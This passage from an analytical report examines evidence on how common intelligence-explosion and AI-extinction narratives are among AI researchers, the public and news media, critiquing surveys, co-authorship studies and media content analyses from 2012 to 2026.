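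Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* shows how the community controls entry. Many alignment researchers post their results on LessWrong or its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, instead of waiting months for a conference to review them. To join the Alignment Forum, even researchers who work on alignment for a living must earn the trust of existing members. David Krueger, a co-author of the interview study with 25 researchers, asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual places. One answer was that they already worked with everybody they wanted to talk to.

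Transformer is part of this community, since its main funder, Coefficient Giving, is also a major funder of AI safety. That makes its criticism more credible, because it had little to gain from embarrassing its funder's other grantees. The community is also growing quickly, with applications to MATS up about twentyfold in three years, so many newer members may not share the founders' outlook.

Selective forums and close friendships are common in other academic fields too. Ahmed and colleagues chose to study only one community, so they cannot show that it is more closed than AI ethics, for example. But they show how a small group could keep discussing a question for years while most academics ignored it.

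A community that sets an agenda can still lose control of it. Anthis and colleagues point out that if someone warns that superintelligence is coming and needs strict regulation, investors may hear only the first part. Their example is Altman's 2023 statement that Yudkowsky, who wants AI development stopped, had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman helped make that decision, so his account deserves some weight, although he may also have enjoyed crediting a critic.

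### Who writes papers with whom

AI ethics researchers mostly study present harms such as bias, while AI safety researchers concentrate on controlling advanced systems. Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how separate the two fields are. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and used keywords and then a language model to select 6,442 about safety or ethics.

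The study maps co-authorship rather than citations because it treats citations as a noisier sign of engagement. It links two researchers if they have written a paper together. The network shows who collaborates with whom, but not whether people in one field read the other's work.

A paper counted as pure safety if it matched only safety keywords, as pure ethics if it matched only ethics keywords, and as mixed if it matched both. About 45 per cent of the papers were pure safety, 46 per cent pure ethics and under 10 per cent mixed. Roytburg and Miller classified each author the same way, based on all of that person's papers, and left out anyone with only one paper, which reduced the network to 4,564 people.

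Roytburg and Miller measured homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves, as the share of collaborations that join two authors from the same field. They report that 83.1 per cent of collaborations joined either two people who work exclusively on safety or two who work exclusively on ethics. Random mixing between two groups of equal size would give about 50 per cent.

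Their own figures cast doubt on that conclusion. They report that 73.5 per cent of safety researchers' collaborations are with other safety researchers, and 68.2 per cent of ethics researchers' collaborations are with other ethics researchers. For every 100 collaborations between the fields, this implies about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics. That makes 491 of 591 collaborations, or 83.1 per cent, within a field, and none that involve a mixed author. But 51 per cent of the authors in the network are mixed, so the calculation seems to have either left them out or assigned each of them to one side.

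If the analysis left out mixed authors, the 83.1 per cent covers only collaborations among people who have worked in just one of the fields, and exaggerates the separation. A single keyword is enough to class an author as mixed, so the 51 per cent probably exaggerates how many people really work in both fields.

Roytburg and Miller also traced the shortest chain of co-authors from each safety researcher to each ethics researcher. They found that 58 per cent of these chains run through the best-connected 1 per cent of authors, or about 46 people. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, 52.9 per cent of the chains still ran through the top 1 per cent. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few prolific authors who link researchers throughout the network, whatever their field.

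It is easier to defend the more modest claim that the safety and ethics fields are further apart than chance would make them, but not cut off from each other. Chains of up to five links connect 16.9 per cent of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5 per cent when the field labels are assigned at random.

The network is also an imperfect guide to who believes in an intelligence explosion. Roytburg and Miller use "safety" broadly, to include work on making models robust to unfamiliar data, which requires no view about superintelligence. They also exclude forum posts and preprints (papers shared online before review), where much of the community that Ahmed and colleagues describe publishes its work.

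### Agendas and headcounts

A few interviews can reveal a group's agenda because people can report on more than their own opinions. Seven company researchers separately said that their colleagues often discuss AI improving itself, and their agreement is good evidence of what people talk about at those companies. The British specialists were similarly well placed to describe what grant reviewers wanted. The intelligence explosion was on the agenda at the leading AI companies in 2025, but much less so at the universities that participants described. The interviews don't show that these discussions changed what the companies did.

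To estimate how common a belief is, a study needs a sample in which every member of a defined group has a known chance of being included, and most of those invited must reply. None of these studies tried to meet that standard. Field and colleagues say they make no definitive claims about a consensus among AI researchers.

Of the 182 researchers invited, 25 were interviewed, and 20 of those 25 ranked automated AI research among the gravest risks. The share of all 182 who hold that view could therefore be anywhere from 11 per cent, if none of the other 157 share it, to 97 per cent, if all of them do.

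## What surveys say experts and the public believe

The 25 interviews with AI researchers don't show how many of their colleagues believe in an intelligence explosion. Surveys can give a better estimate because they reach thousands of people from a defined group. In the best of these surveys, from October 2023, about three in ten researchers thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was likely to be correct and just under half thought it unlikely, so neither view had a majority.

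### The poll behind *Superintelligence*

Bostrom and Müller ran one of the expert surveys that Bostrom used in *Superintelligence*. Between November 2012 and May 2013, they sent a short questionnaire to 549 people in four groups, and 170 replied (Müller and Bostrom, 2016, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*). They asked about a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and avoided terms such as "singularity", which might have linked the poll to one camp.

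The median respondent gave a 50 per cent chance that such a machine would exist by 2040. The median respondent also gave a 10 per cent chance that machines would greatly surpass everyone in most professions within two years of that point, and a 75 per cent chance that they would within thirty. On average, respondents put the probability of a bad or extremely bad outcome for humanity at 31 per cent, which the paper's abstract rounds to "about one in three".

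| Group | Invited | Replied | Median chance of superintelligence within 30 years | Average chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 60% | 18% |
| Participants in two 2012 conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 72 | 90% | 24% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 250 | 26 | 55% | 6% |
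| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 100 | 29 | 50% | 8% |
| All | 549 | 170 | 75% | 18% |

The totals depend heavily on who replied. People from the conferences on general intelligence, who were committed to building it, supplied 42 per cent of the replies. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the meetings that both conference groups attended, and their invitation mentioned Bostrom's forthcoming book. Among the 29 most-cited authors who replied, the average chance they gave of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 21 per cent. The poll is good evidence that some leading researchers took the danger seriously, but it does not reliably show how many did.

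Such concern also predates Bostrom's book. In 1972 Donald Michie, whose Edinburgh laboratory Lighthill was about to criticise, polled 67 British and American computer scientists. Asked about the risk of an eventual takeover by intelligent machines, about half of those who answered called it "negligible" and most of the others called it "substantial".

### The intelligence explosion question

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has led a more systematic series of surveys since 2016. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the October 2023 survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). They looked for everyone who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals in 2022, and found 18,459 working email addresses. They offered $50 for taking part, and 2,778 people did, 15 per cent of those contacted.

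To keep the survey short, Grace and colleagues put most questions to random subsets of these people. At most about 330 saw the question about the argument for an intelligence explosion, and only 299 answered it. The argument was that if AI systems "do nearly all research and development", better AI "will accelerate the pace of technological progress, including further progress in AI". Within five years, this loop "could cause technological progress to become more than an order of magnitude faster". Respondents said how likely they found the argument "to be broadly correct".

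AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives the full distribution of answers, and its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives the answers from the two earlier waves.

| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | 2016 (232 people) | 2022 (386 people) | 2023 (299 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 7% | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 26% | 20% |
| About even (41–60%) | 22% | 21% | 24% |
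| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 26% | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 25% | 20% | 23% |

In 2023, only 29 per cent of respondents chose "likely" or "quite likely" for the argument. Adding the middle row, for those who gave it about an even chance, brings the total to 53 per cent. But the middle row includes people who put the chance at 41 per cent and so think the argument is more likely wrong than right. Counting that row with the bottom two instead gives 71 per cent who thought the argument had about an even chance or less.

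AI Impacts used the first kind of total, 54 per cent, in its summary of the 2022 results. A caption in the preprint of the later paper (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) goes further, describing a majority who think there is at least about an even chance that progress *becomes* more than ten times faster within five years of human-level AI. Respondents were asked about an argument that it *could*, which is easier to accept.

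Other random subsets of respondents answered two related questions, assuming that machines could already do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median estimate of the chance that technological progress would then speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, was 20 per cent within two years and 80 per cent within thirty. For the chance that machines would be vastly better than people at every profession, the medians were 10 and 60 per cent. Researchers mostly expected enormous change eventually, but not the sudden leap implied by the term "intelligence explosion".

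These opinions have barely moved. If each respondent is counted at the midpoint of the band they chose, the average chance that the argument is correct was about 44 per cent in 2016, 45 in 2022 and 44 in 2023. With 299 people, the sampling error is about three percentage points either way, so the small shifts between surveys could be due to chance. Expectations about timing changed much more. Researchers gave even odds of machines outperforming people at every task by 2060 in the 2022 survey, before ChatGPT's release, and by 2047 in the 2023 survey, after it. ChatGPT and its rivals may have persuaded researchers that such machines would come sooner without changing their minds about what would happen next.

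### How much the wording matters

The 2047 forecast was for machines that can do every *task* better and more cheaply than people. Grace and colleagues asked other respondents about machines that can do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, and their forecast gave even odds by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. One possible reason for the 69-year gap is that the occupations group first had to think about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver.

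Forecasts also depend on the format of the answer. Respondents who named the year by which the chance of human-level machines would reach 50 per cent put it 17 years away. When others gave the chance for each of several fixed dates, their answers implied 34 years.

The answers about extinction are inconsistent. One group gave a median estimate of 5 per cent for the chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Another group gave a median of 10 per cent for the chance that this would happen because people could not control AI. Losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome, so the second chance cannot be higher than the first. Different people answered the two questions, but the inconsistency is unlikely to be due to chance, because the groups were large and the same thing had happened in 2022.

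Grace and colleagues also cite a more extreme case, a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and others. The participants were college graduates who were not AI experts. Some saw the odds of rare events, such as being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk from AI were nearly a million times lower than those of participants who simply gave a percentage.

These percentages are too unstable to be good forecasts, but they do show that some people who work on AI take the danger seriously, which is one of Grace's main reasons for publishing them. In 2023, 38 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

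### Worries that researchers raise themselves

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, used an open-ended question. In June and July 2024 they asked people who had posted AI papers online, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted the 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning each answer to up to three.

Only 3.4 per cent of the researchers' answers, or about 126, mentioned existential risk. More mentioned malicious use (10.6 per cent), misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8), jobs (7.1), hype (5.1) and privacy (4.0).

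O'Donovan and colleagues present the figure of 3 per cent for existential risk as a corrective to the field of AI safety, but their category is narrow. They separately counted alignment and control (4.0 per cent), superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0), unspecified fears about safety (1.6) and human disempowerment (1.0). Together with existential risk, these come to 12 per cent at most, since one answer could fall into several categories. A fair estimate is therefore that between 3 and 12 per cent of researchers put something like loss of control first. Even at the upper figure, nearly nine in ten named something else.

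This is compatible with Grace's results. A researcher might put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent, agree that it deserves substantial concern, and still write "misinformation" in the blank space because it is already happening. When Grace and colleagues asked how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserved, 86 per cent of respondents said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with the wrong goals ranked seventh by the number of people who chose "extreme concern", and a world in which such systems reduce humans' role in making decisions ranked tenth.

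In the 2023 survey, 55 per cent of researchers also said that concerns about future risks from AI were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

O'Donovan and colleagues found that belief in artificial general intelligence was much more common than fear of it. Of their respondents, 51 per cent agreed that it was inevitable and 24 per cent disagreed. Those who disagreed were much more likely to name hype as their main worry (10 per cent compared with 2 per cent).

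### Who answers, and who does not

The two teams have criticised each other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues object that an organisation focused on existential risk ran the other survey, and that asking for probabilities treats researchers as prophets. One of its funders was Open Philanthropy, the AI safety funder now called Coefficient Giving. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies that the 2024 survey had a much lower response rate and reported no effort to measure who was missing.

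The two surveys' published response rates are not directly comparable. O'Donovan and colleagues report a rate of 7.6 per cent, which counts everyone who started the survey. Of the 99,516 people they invited, 5.3 per cent finished it and 4.3 per cent were included in the analysis. About 14 per cent of the people Grace and colleagues reached finished their survey.

Non-response biases a survey only if the people who don't respond hold different opinions from those who do. Worried researchers might be keener to take part, so the 2023 invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. Half of the respondents also saw questions about everyday harms before any mention of extinction. Grace's strongest evidence against such a bias comes from respondents who said they had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate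 of the chance of extinction or something similar was 5 per cent, the same as for the whole sample, so high participation by worried researchers cannot explain that result.

The possibility that dismissive researchers stayed away is harder to rule out. In 2024 AI Impacts asked people who had declined its survey to explain why. Twelve did, and two of them objected to the effects they expected the research to have, such as drawing attention from other problems. Twelve people are far too few to estimate how common this objection is.

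Grace's check also shows how easily a survey can make people who have merely heard of an idea appear to believe it. People who could hardly remember thinking about superintelligent machines still gave a probability when asked for one. Only about 10 per cent of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social effects of such machines. Many of the others probably knew of the intelligence explosion as a topic and formed an opinion of it while filling in the form.

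### Expert panels in 2025 and 2026

Respondents gave all of these answers before AI systems wrote most of the code at leading companies. Grace ran another wave of the survey in 2024, but in late 2025 AI Impacts still listed the results as coming soon.

O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 people by a presidential panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which reported in March 2025. Of those surveyed, 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. Sceptics can fairly cite this result against forecasts that depend on scale alone. It is weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion, because the AI systems in that story do research and might find new approaches themselves. In the same survey, 77 per cent put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit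 ahead of directly pursuing general intelligence, but this reflects researchers' priorities rather than their predictions.

The Forecasting Research Institute began surveying a standing panel in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel, which includes AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments. Surveying the same panel repeatedly makes changes in opinion easier to see. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May 2026, both groups expected AI to have a greater impact by 2040 than they had nine months earlier.

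They may have been correcting an earlier mistake. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* cites a 2025 study which found that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI's progress on three standard tests. If forecasters tend to underestimate progress, low forecasts from 2023 deserve less weight than they seemed to at the time.

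The institute first misreported one of the panel's results as a 23 per cent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* was among the critiques pointing out that experts had predicted what share of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description of AI in 2030, not the probability of rapid progress. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected 23 per cent of colleagues to call it rapid, would answer 23 per cent while giving rapid progress no chance. The institute then corrected its wording, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

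Researchers still do not agree on what to ask about an "intelligence explosion". In *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), the evaluation group METR asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters whether AI progress would more than triple in speed if AI matched top human researchers by 2027. Grace's threshold was a tenfold increase in the speed of all technological progress. A person could reasonably expect the first but not the second, so the two surveys could find different levels of belief in an intelligence explosion among people with the same views.

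### What the public worries about

Pollsters mostly ask the public about AI's harms, not about whether machines will improve themselves. In 2023 the UK's Office for National Statistics gave the British public a list of possible negative effects of AI. O'Donovan and colleagues gave researchers the same list a year later, and both groups chose the same top three: disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service, while researchers chose less social contact. Neither group put loss of control in its top four.

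Grace and colleagues compare their results with American polls from 2023, in which misinformation also ranked near the top of people's concerns. About 80 per cent of registered voters in a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll considered it an important concern. In a YouGov survey of 1,000 people, misleading video and audio deepfakes were the most common worry, at 85 per cent.

The figures for jobs vary more. Gallup found that 75 per cent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. In the YouGov poll, 50 per cent were concerned about AI replacing jobs, and in the Harris poll, 68 per cent were concerned about mass unemployment. Grace and colleagues suggest that people are less likely to agree when the scenario is more severe, but this can't be the whole explanation, because more people worried about mass unemployment than about AI replacing jobs, which sounds milder.

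Rankings like these depend on which options the pollster lists. People can't choose extinction if it isn't listed, and listing it will lead some people to choose it who would never have mentioned it themselves. To compare the public with AI researchers on this point, a pollster would have to ask both groups the same open-ended question that O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers. The 2023 polls are also too old to show what people think at the end of 2026.

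The public and researchers clearly differ on AI's benefits. In the British poll, 36 per cent of the public did not think AI could have a positive effect on people's lives, compared with under 1 per cent of researchers. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Luye Bao and others, in which 41 per cent of AI scientists but only 21 per cent of the public expected both high risks and high benefits. These scientists therefore fit neither the hopeful narrative about AI nor the frightening one.

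Familiarity with AI does not reliably make people less worried. In the Harris poll, voters who had tried AI were generally less concerned than those who had not. Yet the researchers in Grace's survey, who knew AI best, were about as concerned as the voters who had never used it. People who choose to try AI may already have been less worried. Only a randomised experiment can separate the effect of using AI, or of reading warnings about it, from people's existing attitudes.

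## How often the narratives appear in news and public discussion

In 2023 critics complained that fears of human extinction had taken over news about AI. In a study of English-language outlets in 27 countries, existential risk came up in about 7 per cent of the articles that reported some harm from AI, or roughly 3 per cent of all the AI articles collected. By that measure the story was rare, though rare stories can still receive prominent coverage.

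### How text studies work

Researchers first choose a corpus, the collection of texts they will analyse, usually by searching a database for keywords. The main danger is that the texts they can get differ from the ones they can't. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), the study of 27 countries, began with links to 1.2 million articles published between January 2022 and October 2024. The researchers narrowed these to about 163,000 from national news outlets whose political leaning a fact-checking site had rated. They could download only 42,853, because most of the others were behind paywalls or had disappeared from the web. Newspapers with paywalls may well cover AI differently from free ones.

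The oldest way to analyse a corpus is hand coding, in which people read each text and assign it to categories. Readers understand context, but they are slow and may disagree. For example, they have to judge why a journalist mentions Skynet, the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films. *Life, but not as we know it* (Goode, 2018) describes journalists using the name both as shorthand for the dangers of advanced AI and to mock people who believe in those dangers.

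Topic models, like the one Anthis and colleagues used before their interviews, can process millions of texts. But the name researchers give a topic, such as "existential risk", may fit only some of the texts grouped under it.

Since 2023, many researchers have used language models to sort articles into categories, based on written definitions. This is fast, but even a small error rate can distort the figure for a rare category. Suppose 30 of 1,000 articles are about extinction. If a model correctly identifies 27 of them but also wrongly flags 3 per cent of the other 970, the count will be 56, nearly twice the true number.

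Allaham and colleagues checked the model they used, OpenAI's GPT-4o, against 1,060 descriptions of harm that two of them had coded by hand. The two coders agreed almost perfectly. GPT-4o put about 15 per cent of the descriptions in plainly wrong categories and others in defensible categories that the coders had not chosen.

### Counts and shares

A count of articles and their share of coverage can give opposite impressions of how common a narrative is. Suppose newspapers publish 1,000 articles about AI in one year and 10,000 in a later year, while the number that mention extinction grows from 20 to 300. The count has risen fifteenfold, but the share has risen only from 2 to 3 per cent, and 97 per cent of the later articles do not mention extinction.

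The share of AI coverage that mentions extinction is the better guide to what journalists emphasise, but the number of mentions is closer to what a regular reader experiences, since someone who reads everything will see extinction mentioned fifteen times as often.

In 2023 a blogger at the University of Nottingham searched a news database for articles on AI and existential risk. The search found more than 2,000 in English since 2005, and the number rose markedly from about 2017. About 200 were in British newspapers, the earliest from 2007. These counts can't show whether journalists had become more interested in existential risk or just in AI, because that would require the total number of AI articles for each year.

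### Thirty years of the *New York Times*

*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) provides the longest record. It covers everything the *New York Times* published from January 1986 to May 2016, more than 3 million articles. Fast and Horvitz extracted over 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", and three online workers labelled each paragraph with the hopes and fears it expressed.

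The workers found only 231 mentions of people losing control of AI in thirty years. The true number may be lower, because Fast and Horvitz accepted a label if one of the three workers chose it. When they tested this rule on another fear, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the labels were wrong. Requiring two workers to agree removed the wrong labels but also lost 41 per cent of the genuine cases.

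The share of newspaper articles about AI that mention loss of control more than tripled between the 1980s and the 2010s. Fast and Horvitz found a similar rise on Reddit between 2010 and 2015, using a classifier trained on the newspaper paragraphs. Optimistic newspaper articles still outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period.

There are few counts of the three narratives by name, and Fast and Horvitz's categories are the nearest substitute. One category, lack of progress, covered disappointments like those that led to an AI winter. It peaked in 1988 and then declined, and many of the later articles in it looked back at old disappointments instead of reporting new ones. The volume of AI coverage also fell from 1987 to a low in 1995, which fits Haigh's account of a real slump after expert systems failed.

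Fast and Horvitz also had separate categories for a singularity that benefits people, for example by making them immortal, and one that harms them. They highlighted no clear trend in either, and they had no category for an intelligence explosion.

### Existential risk in the news from 2022 to 2024

Allaham and colleagues used GPT-4o to list every negative effect of AI that each article reported. It found at least one effect in each of 16,312 articles, and then sorted the effects into categories. The table gives the share of those articles that mentioned each kind of risk, and an article could mention several.

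| Kind of risk | Examples | Share of articles reporting harm |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Lost jobs, deception in elections | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Breaches of privacy, discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance on AI, loss of human creativity | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Child abuse material, hate speech | 8.3% |
| Existential | Human extinction, loss of control over AI | 7.2% |
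| Environmental | Energy and water use | 1.9% |

Existential risk came fifth among the six categories of harm that Allaham and colleagues counted. They had defined twelve but dropped the other six because GPT-4o missed too many of the examples that people had found, so the rank of existential risk among all twelve is unknown. The figure of 7.2 per cent is also calculated without the AI articles that reported no harm. About 1,180 articles mentioned existential risk, which is 2.8 per cent of the 42,853 the researchers downloaded. Some of those will have been about misaligned AI or AI-driven war rather than machines that improve themselves, so the intelligence explosion must have been rarer still.

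The share was highest in Europe and the Middle East and lowest in Africa. It was about 9 per cent in Europe and 6.7 per cent in North America. Allaham and colleagues write that existential risk ranked fourth in Europe, but it ranks fifth in their figures, behind content safety at 11.5 per cent. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk more often than left-leaning ones (9.1 per cent compared with 6.8). The share reached 23.1 per cent among right-leaning outlets in Oceania, but the sample contained very few articles from them.

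The same three researchers used a different list of risks in a second study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), which covers 12,385 articles reporting harm in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. In this study, 20 per cent of the American articles fell into a category called AI system safety, failures and limitations, about three times the share that the first study found for existential risk in North America. The share is higher mostly because this category includes ordinary malfunctions, such as unreliable chatbots, as well as extinction.

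Within that category, right-leaning American outlets wrote about AI annihilating humankind, while left-leaning ones were more likely to write about ChatGPT's easily broken safeguards. But right-leaning outlets reported most often on malicious uses of AI (43.1 per cent of their articles), a theme that included complaints that the government was making AI "woke". Left-leaning and centrist outlets emphasised economic and environmental harm more, which only 25.7 per cent of right-leaning articles mentioned.

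The second study does not independently confirm the first. Both took articles from the same database and months, so their samples probably overlap a good deal.

### The surge of 2023

An average over 34 months can hide a short burst of coverage. If articles were spread evenly across the months, existential risk could appear in 30 per cent of them in one month and 6.5 per cent in each of the other 33, and the average would still be 7.2 per cent. Such a burst would most likely have come in the spring of 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published its call for a pause and the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on extinction.

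News coverage of AI became more anxious after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compared 5,846 articles from the six months before and after the launch. The study used software to find words that evoke a type of situation, such as a warning or a risk. The share of articles with at least one type related to danger rose from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent, and the share of warnings tripled.

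Words like "risk", "harm" and "safe" were enough to trigger these labels, so the rise includes mentions of every sort of danger. Ryazanov and colleagues also noticed more references to unspecified "AI risks". Their study period ended at about the time the extinction statement appeared, so it would have missed nearly all the coverage that followed.

The Hertie School's *Anita Gohdes* (2024), a summary of later research, reports that AI news surged in 2023, that 46 per cent of articles on generative AI were negative, and that positive coverage declined. These studies show that the news became more negative after ChatGPT, but not how much of the negative coverage was about extinction, since it also included articles about deepfakes, energy use and cheating. Measuring the peak in coverage of extinction would require that subject's share of the news month by month.

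### North America and the rest of the world

American journalists write more cautionary stories about AI than journalists in several other regions, but they also write more negatively about other subjects. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, studied 8,924 articles about AI from 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East, published between January 2022 and September 2024. They asked two language models for the moral of each article. For comparison, they used 4,000 articles that matched a search for "AI", some only because they mentioned Air India, but were not really about it.

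The morals of North American articles were more often about scepticism, risk, exploitation and greed than about progress or cooperation. A third of North American articles on AI were negative in tone, compared with 13 to 15 per cent elsewhere. The share was higher, at 41 per cent, among the North American comparison articles.

Before any adjustment, North American articles on AI were 15.1 percentage points more likely than others to carry a cautionary moral. The gap shrank to 5 points when Piper and Pearman adjusted for tone, but this may be an overcorrection, since an article can be negative in tone because its moral is a warning. The comparison with other news is firmer evidence that the caution isn't specific to AI.

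The two models chose rather different keywords for the morals, but the North American gap appeared with each model. The cautionary category includes lessons about ethics, regulation and responsibility, so a cautionary moral need not involve catastrophe.

Piper and Pearman's Chinese sources publish in English, largely for foreign readers, so they are a poor guide to what people in China read about AI. The little evidence on news in other languages suggests that it does not always follow the English-language pattern. Coverage on Chilean news sites moved from concern to optimism after ChatGPT's launch, according to *Framing artificial intelligence in Chilean digital press*, while worry was growing in the English-language coverage that Ryazanov and colleagues studied.

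The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of AI coverage in the *New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023. A recurring theme throughout was "open-ended technological inevitability", roughly the idea that AI will keep advancing whatever anyone does and that its results are uncertain. This theme partly resembles the singularity, but it doesn't include superintelligence or a decisive moment. A search for the word "singularity" would miss it, so counts of phrases may understate how far parts of these narratives have spread.

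### Who gets quoted

The choice of sources helps explain how the news covers AI. In 2018 researchers at Oxford's Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism examined eight months of AI news in six British outlets. Their factsheet, *An Industry-Led Debate*, found that journalists often repeated companies' self-interested claims about what AI could do. Nearly 60 per cent of the articles were about companies' products, announcements and initiatives, according to the institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*.

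A third of the sources in those articles came from industry and about 17 per cent were academics. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* tracked news mentions of the 150 most-cited AI academics in Britain and the United States and found that a very small group received most of them.

More recent American figures are more lopsided. Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, analysed a sample of *New York Times* articles on AI from January to March 2024. Of the people quoted, 67 per cent worked for commercial technology companies. Only 3.5 per cent of the people mentioned came from civil society organisations, the category that includes most campaigners. Barakat also found that the newspaper tended to call company staff "experts" while presenting experts from elsewhere as sceptics or outsiders. The sample covers only one newspaper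 over three months, and company staff are bound to feature heavily in business stories.

Much of the news led by industry is optimistic, but people in industry also supply some of the most quotable warnings, such as the extinction statement of May 2023. Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the statement had more than 350 signatories, and led with the names of Altman and Hassabis. Techdirt's *2023*, a hostile review of what its headline called "the year of AI panic", points out that the statement's organiser, the Center for AI Safety, got over 90 per cent of its money from Open Philanthropy. Campaigners whom reporters seldom quote can thus get their message into the news if chief executives sign it.

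### Does doom dominate the media?

Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* argues that dystopian depictions of AI have far outweighed utopian ones, citing studies from early 2023. Bode's *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (September 2026) blames a "press obsession" with doomsday for hiding what he considers a deadlier problem, the failure of public regulators.

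Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute, reached nearly the opposite conclusion in Nieman Lab's *How uncritical news coverage feeds the AI hype machine* (2024). He accepted that some coverage was sensational and illustrated with killer robots, but thought most of it was led by industry, generally positive and too trusting. He cited a review of 30 studies that found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing", and Canadian research that found few critical voices in the established media.

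Nielsen and Freethink disagree partly because their evidence covers different periods. Most of the research Nielsen cited came from before the boom in generative AI, as he acknowledged. His case is strong for the years up to 2022 but weaker for 2023, when nearly half of the articles on generative AI were negative. Freethink's evidence comes from a few unusual months.

The two sides also compare different things. Dystopian articles could outnumber utopian ones while both remained a small part of the total, since most articles about AI cover products, companies and jobs. If "dominates" means that extinction appears more often than other subjects, the claim is false for January 2022 to October 2024. Even among articles that reported harm, societal risks appeared seven times as often as extinction.

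None of these corpora extends beyond October 2024. The most intense public discussion came almost two years later, so Bode's accusation against the press in September 2026 has not yet been tested.

### How a rare story can lead

Text studies normally give every article the same weight, although editors and audiences treat the first item on the evening news as more important than a paragraph on an inside page. *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance* (Bonilla, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the evening news programmes of ABC and NBC, two of the largest American networks, led with the danger that AI might destroy humanity. Bonilla writes for NewsBusters, a conservative group that looks for bias in the media, and he accused the networks of campaigning for regulation that would benefit large AI companies. His reading of their motives is partisan, but his claim about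 the lead stories is easy to check.

The story began when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at Anthropic for four months, announced on X that he was leaving and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that the post drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, then publicly backed him and put the chance of human extinction within ten years at over 10 per cent.

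As Axios pointed out, Hinton, Musk and Amodei had been giving estimates of this kind for years. Repeated estimates are hard to turn into a news story, whereas a resignation has a date and a person who gave something up. The speakers' employer mattered too. Hubinger's warning was remarkable because he worked for a company that was building the technology and about to sell shares to the public. Gradual harms such as biased software seldom produce a comparable event, even though more articles cover them over a year.

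The post's huge number of views doesn't show that it persuaded many people, because X can count one person several times and many who saw the post may have dismissed it. Experiments, such as those by Hoes and Gilardi (2025) in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, can test whether warnings like this change what readers think.

Headlines can also make a story more prominent than its share of articles suggests, because many people read only the headline. The *New York Times* put "Risk of Extinction" in its headline about the 2023 statement. But a large international study, which *The guarded engagement loop* summarises, found that most headlines about AI were neutral and that about 24 per cent of headlines in richer countries were negative. An alarming headline at the top of a front page may still reach more people than dozens of less prominent neutral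 ones.

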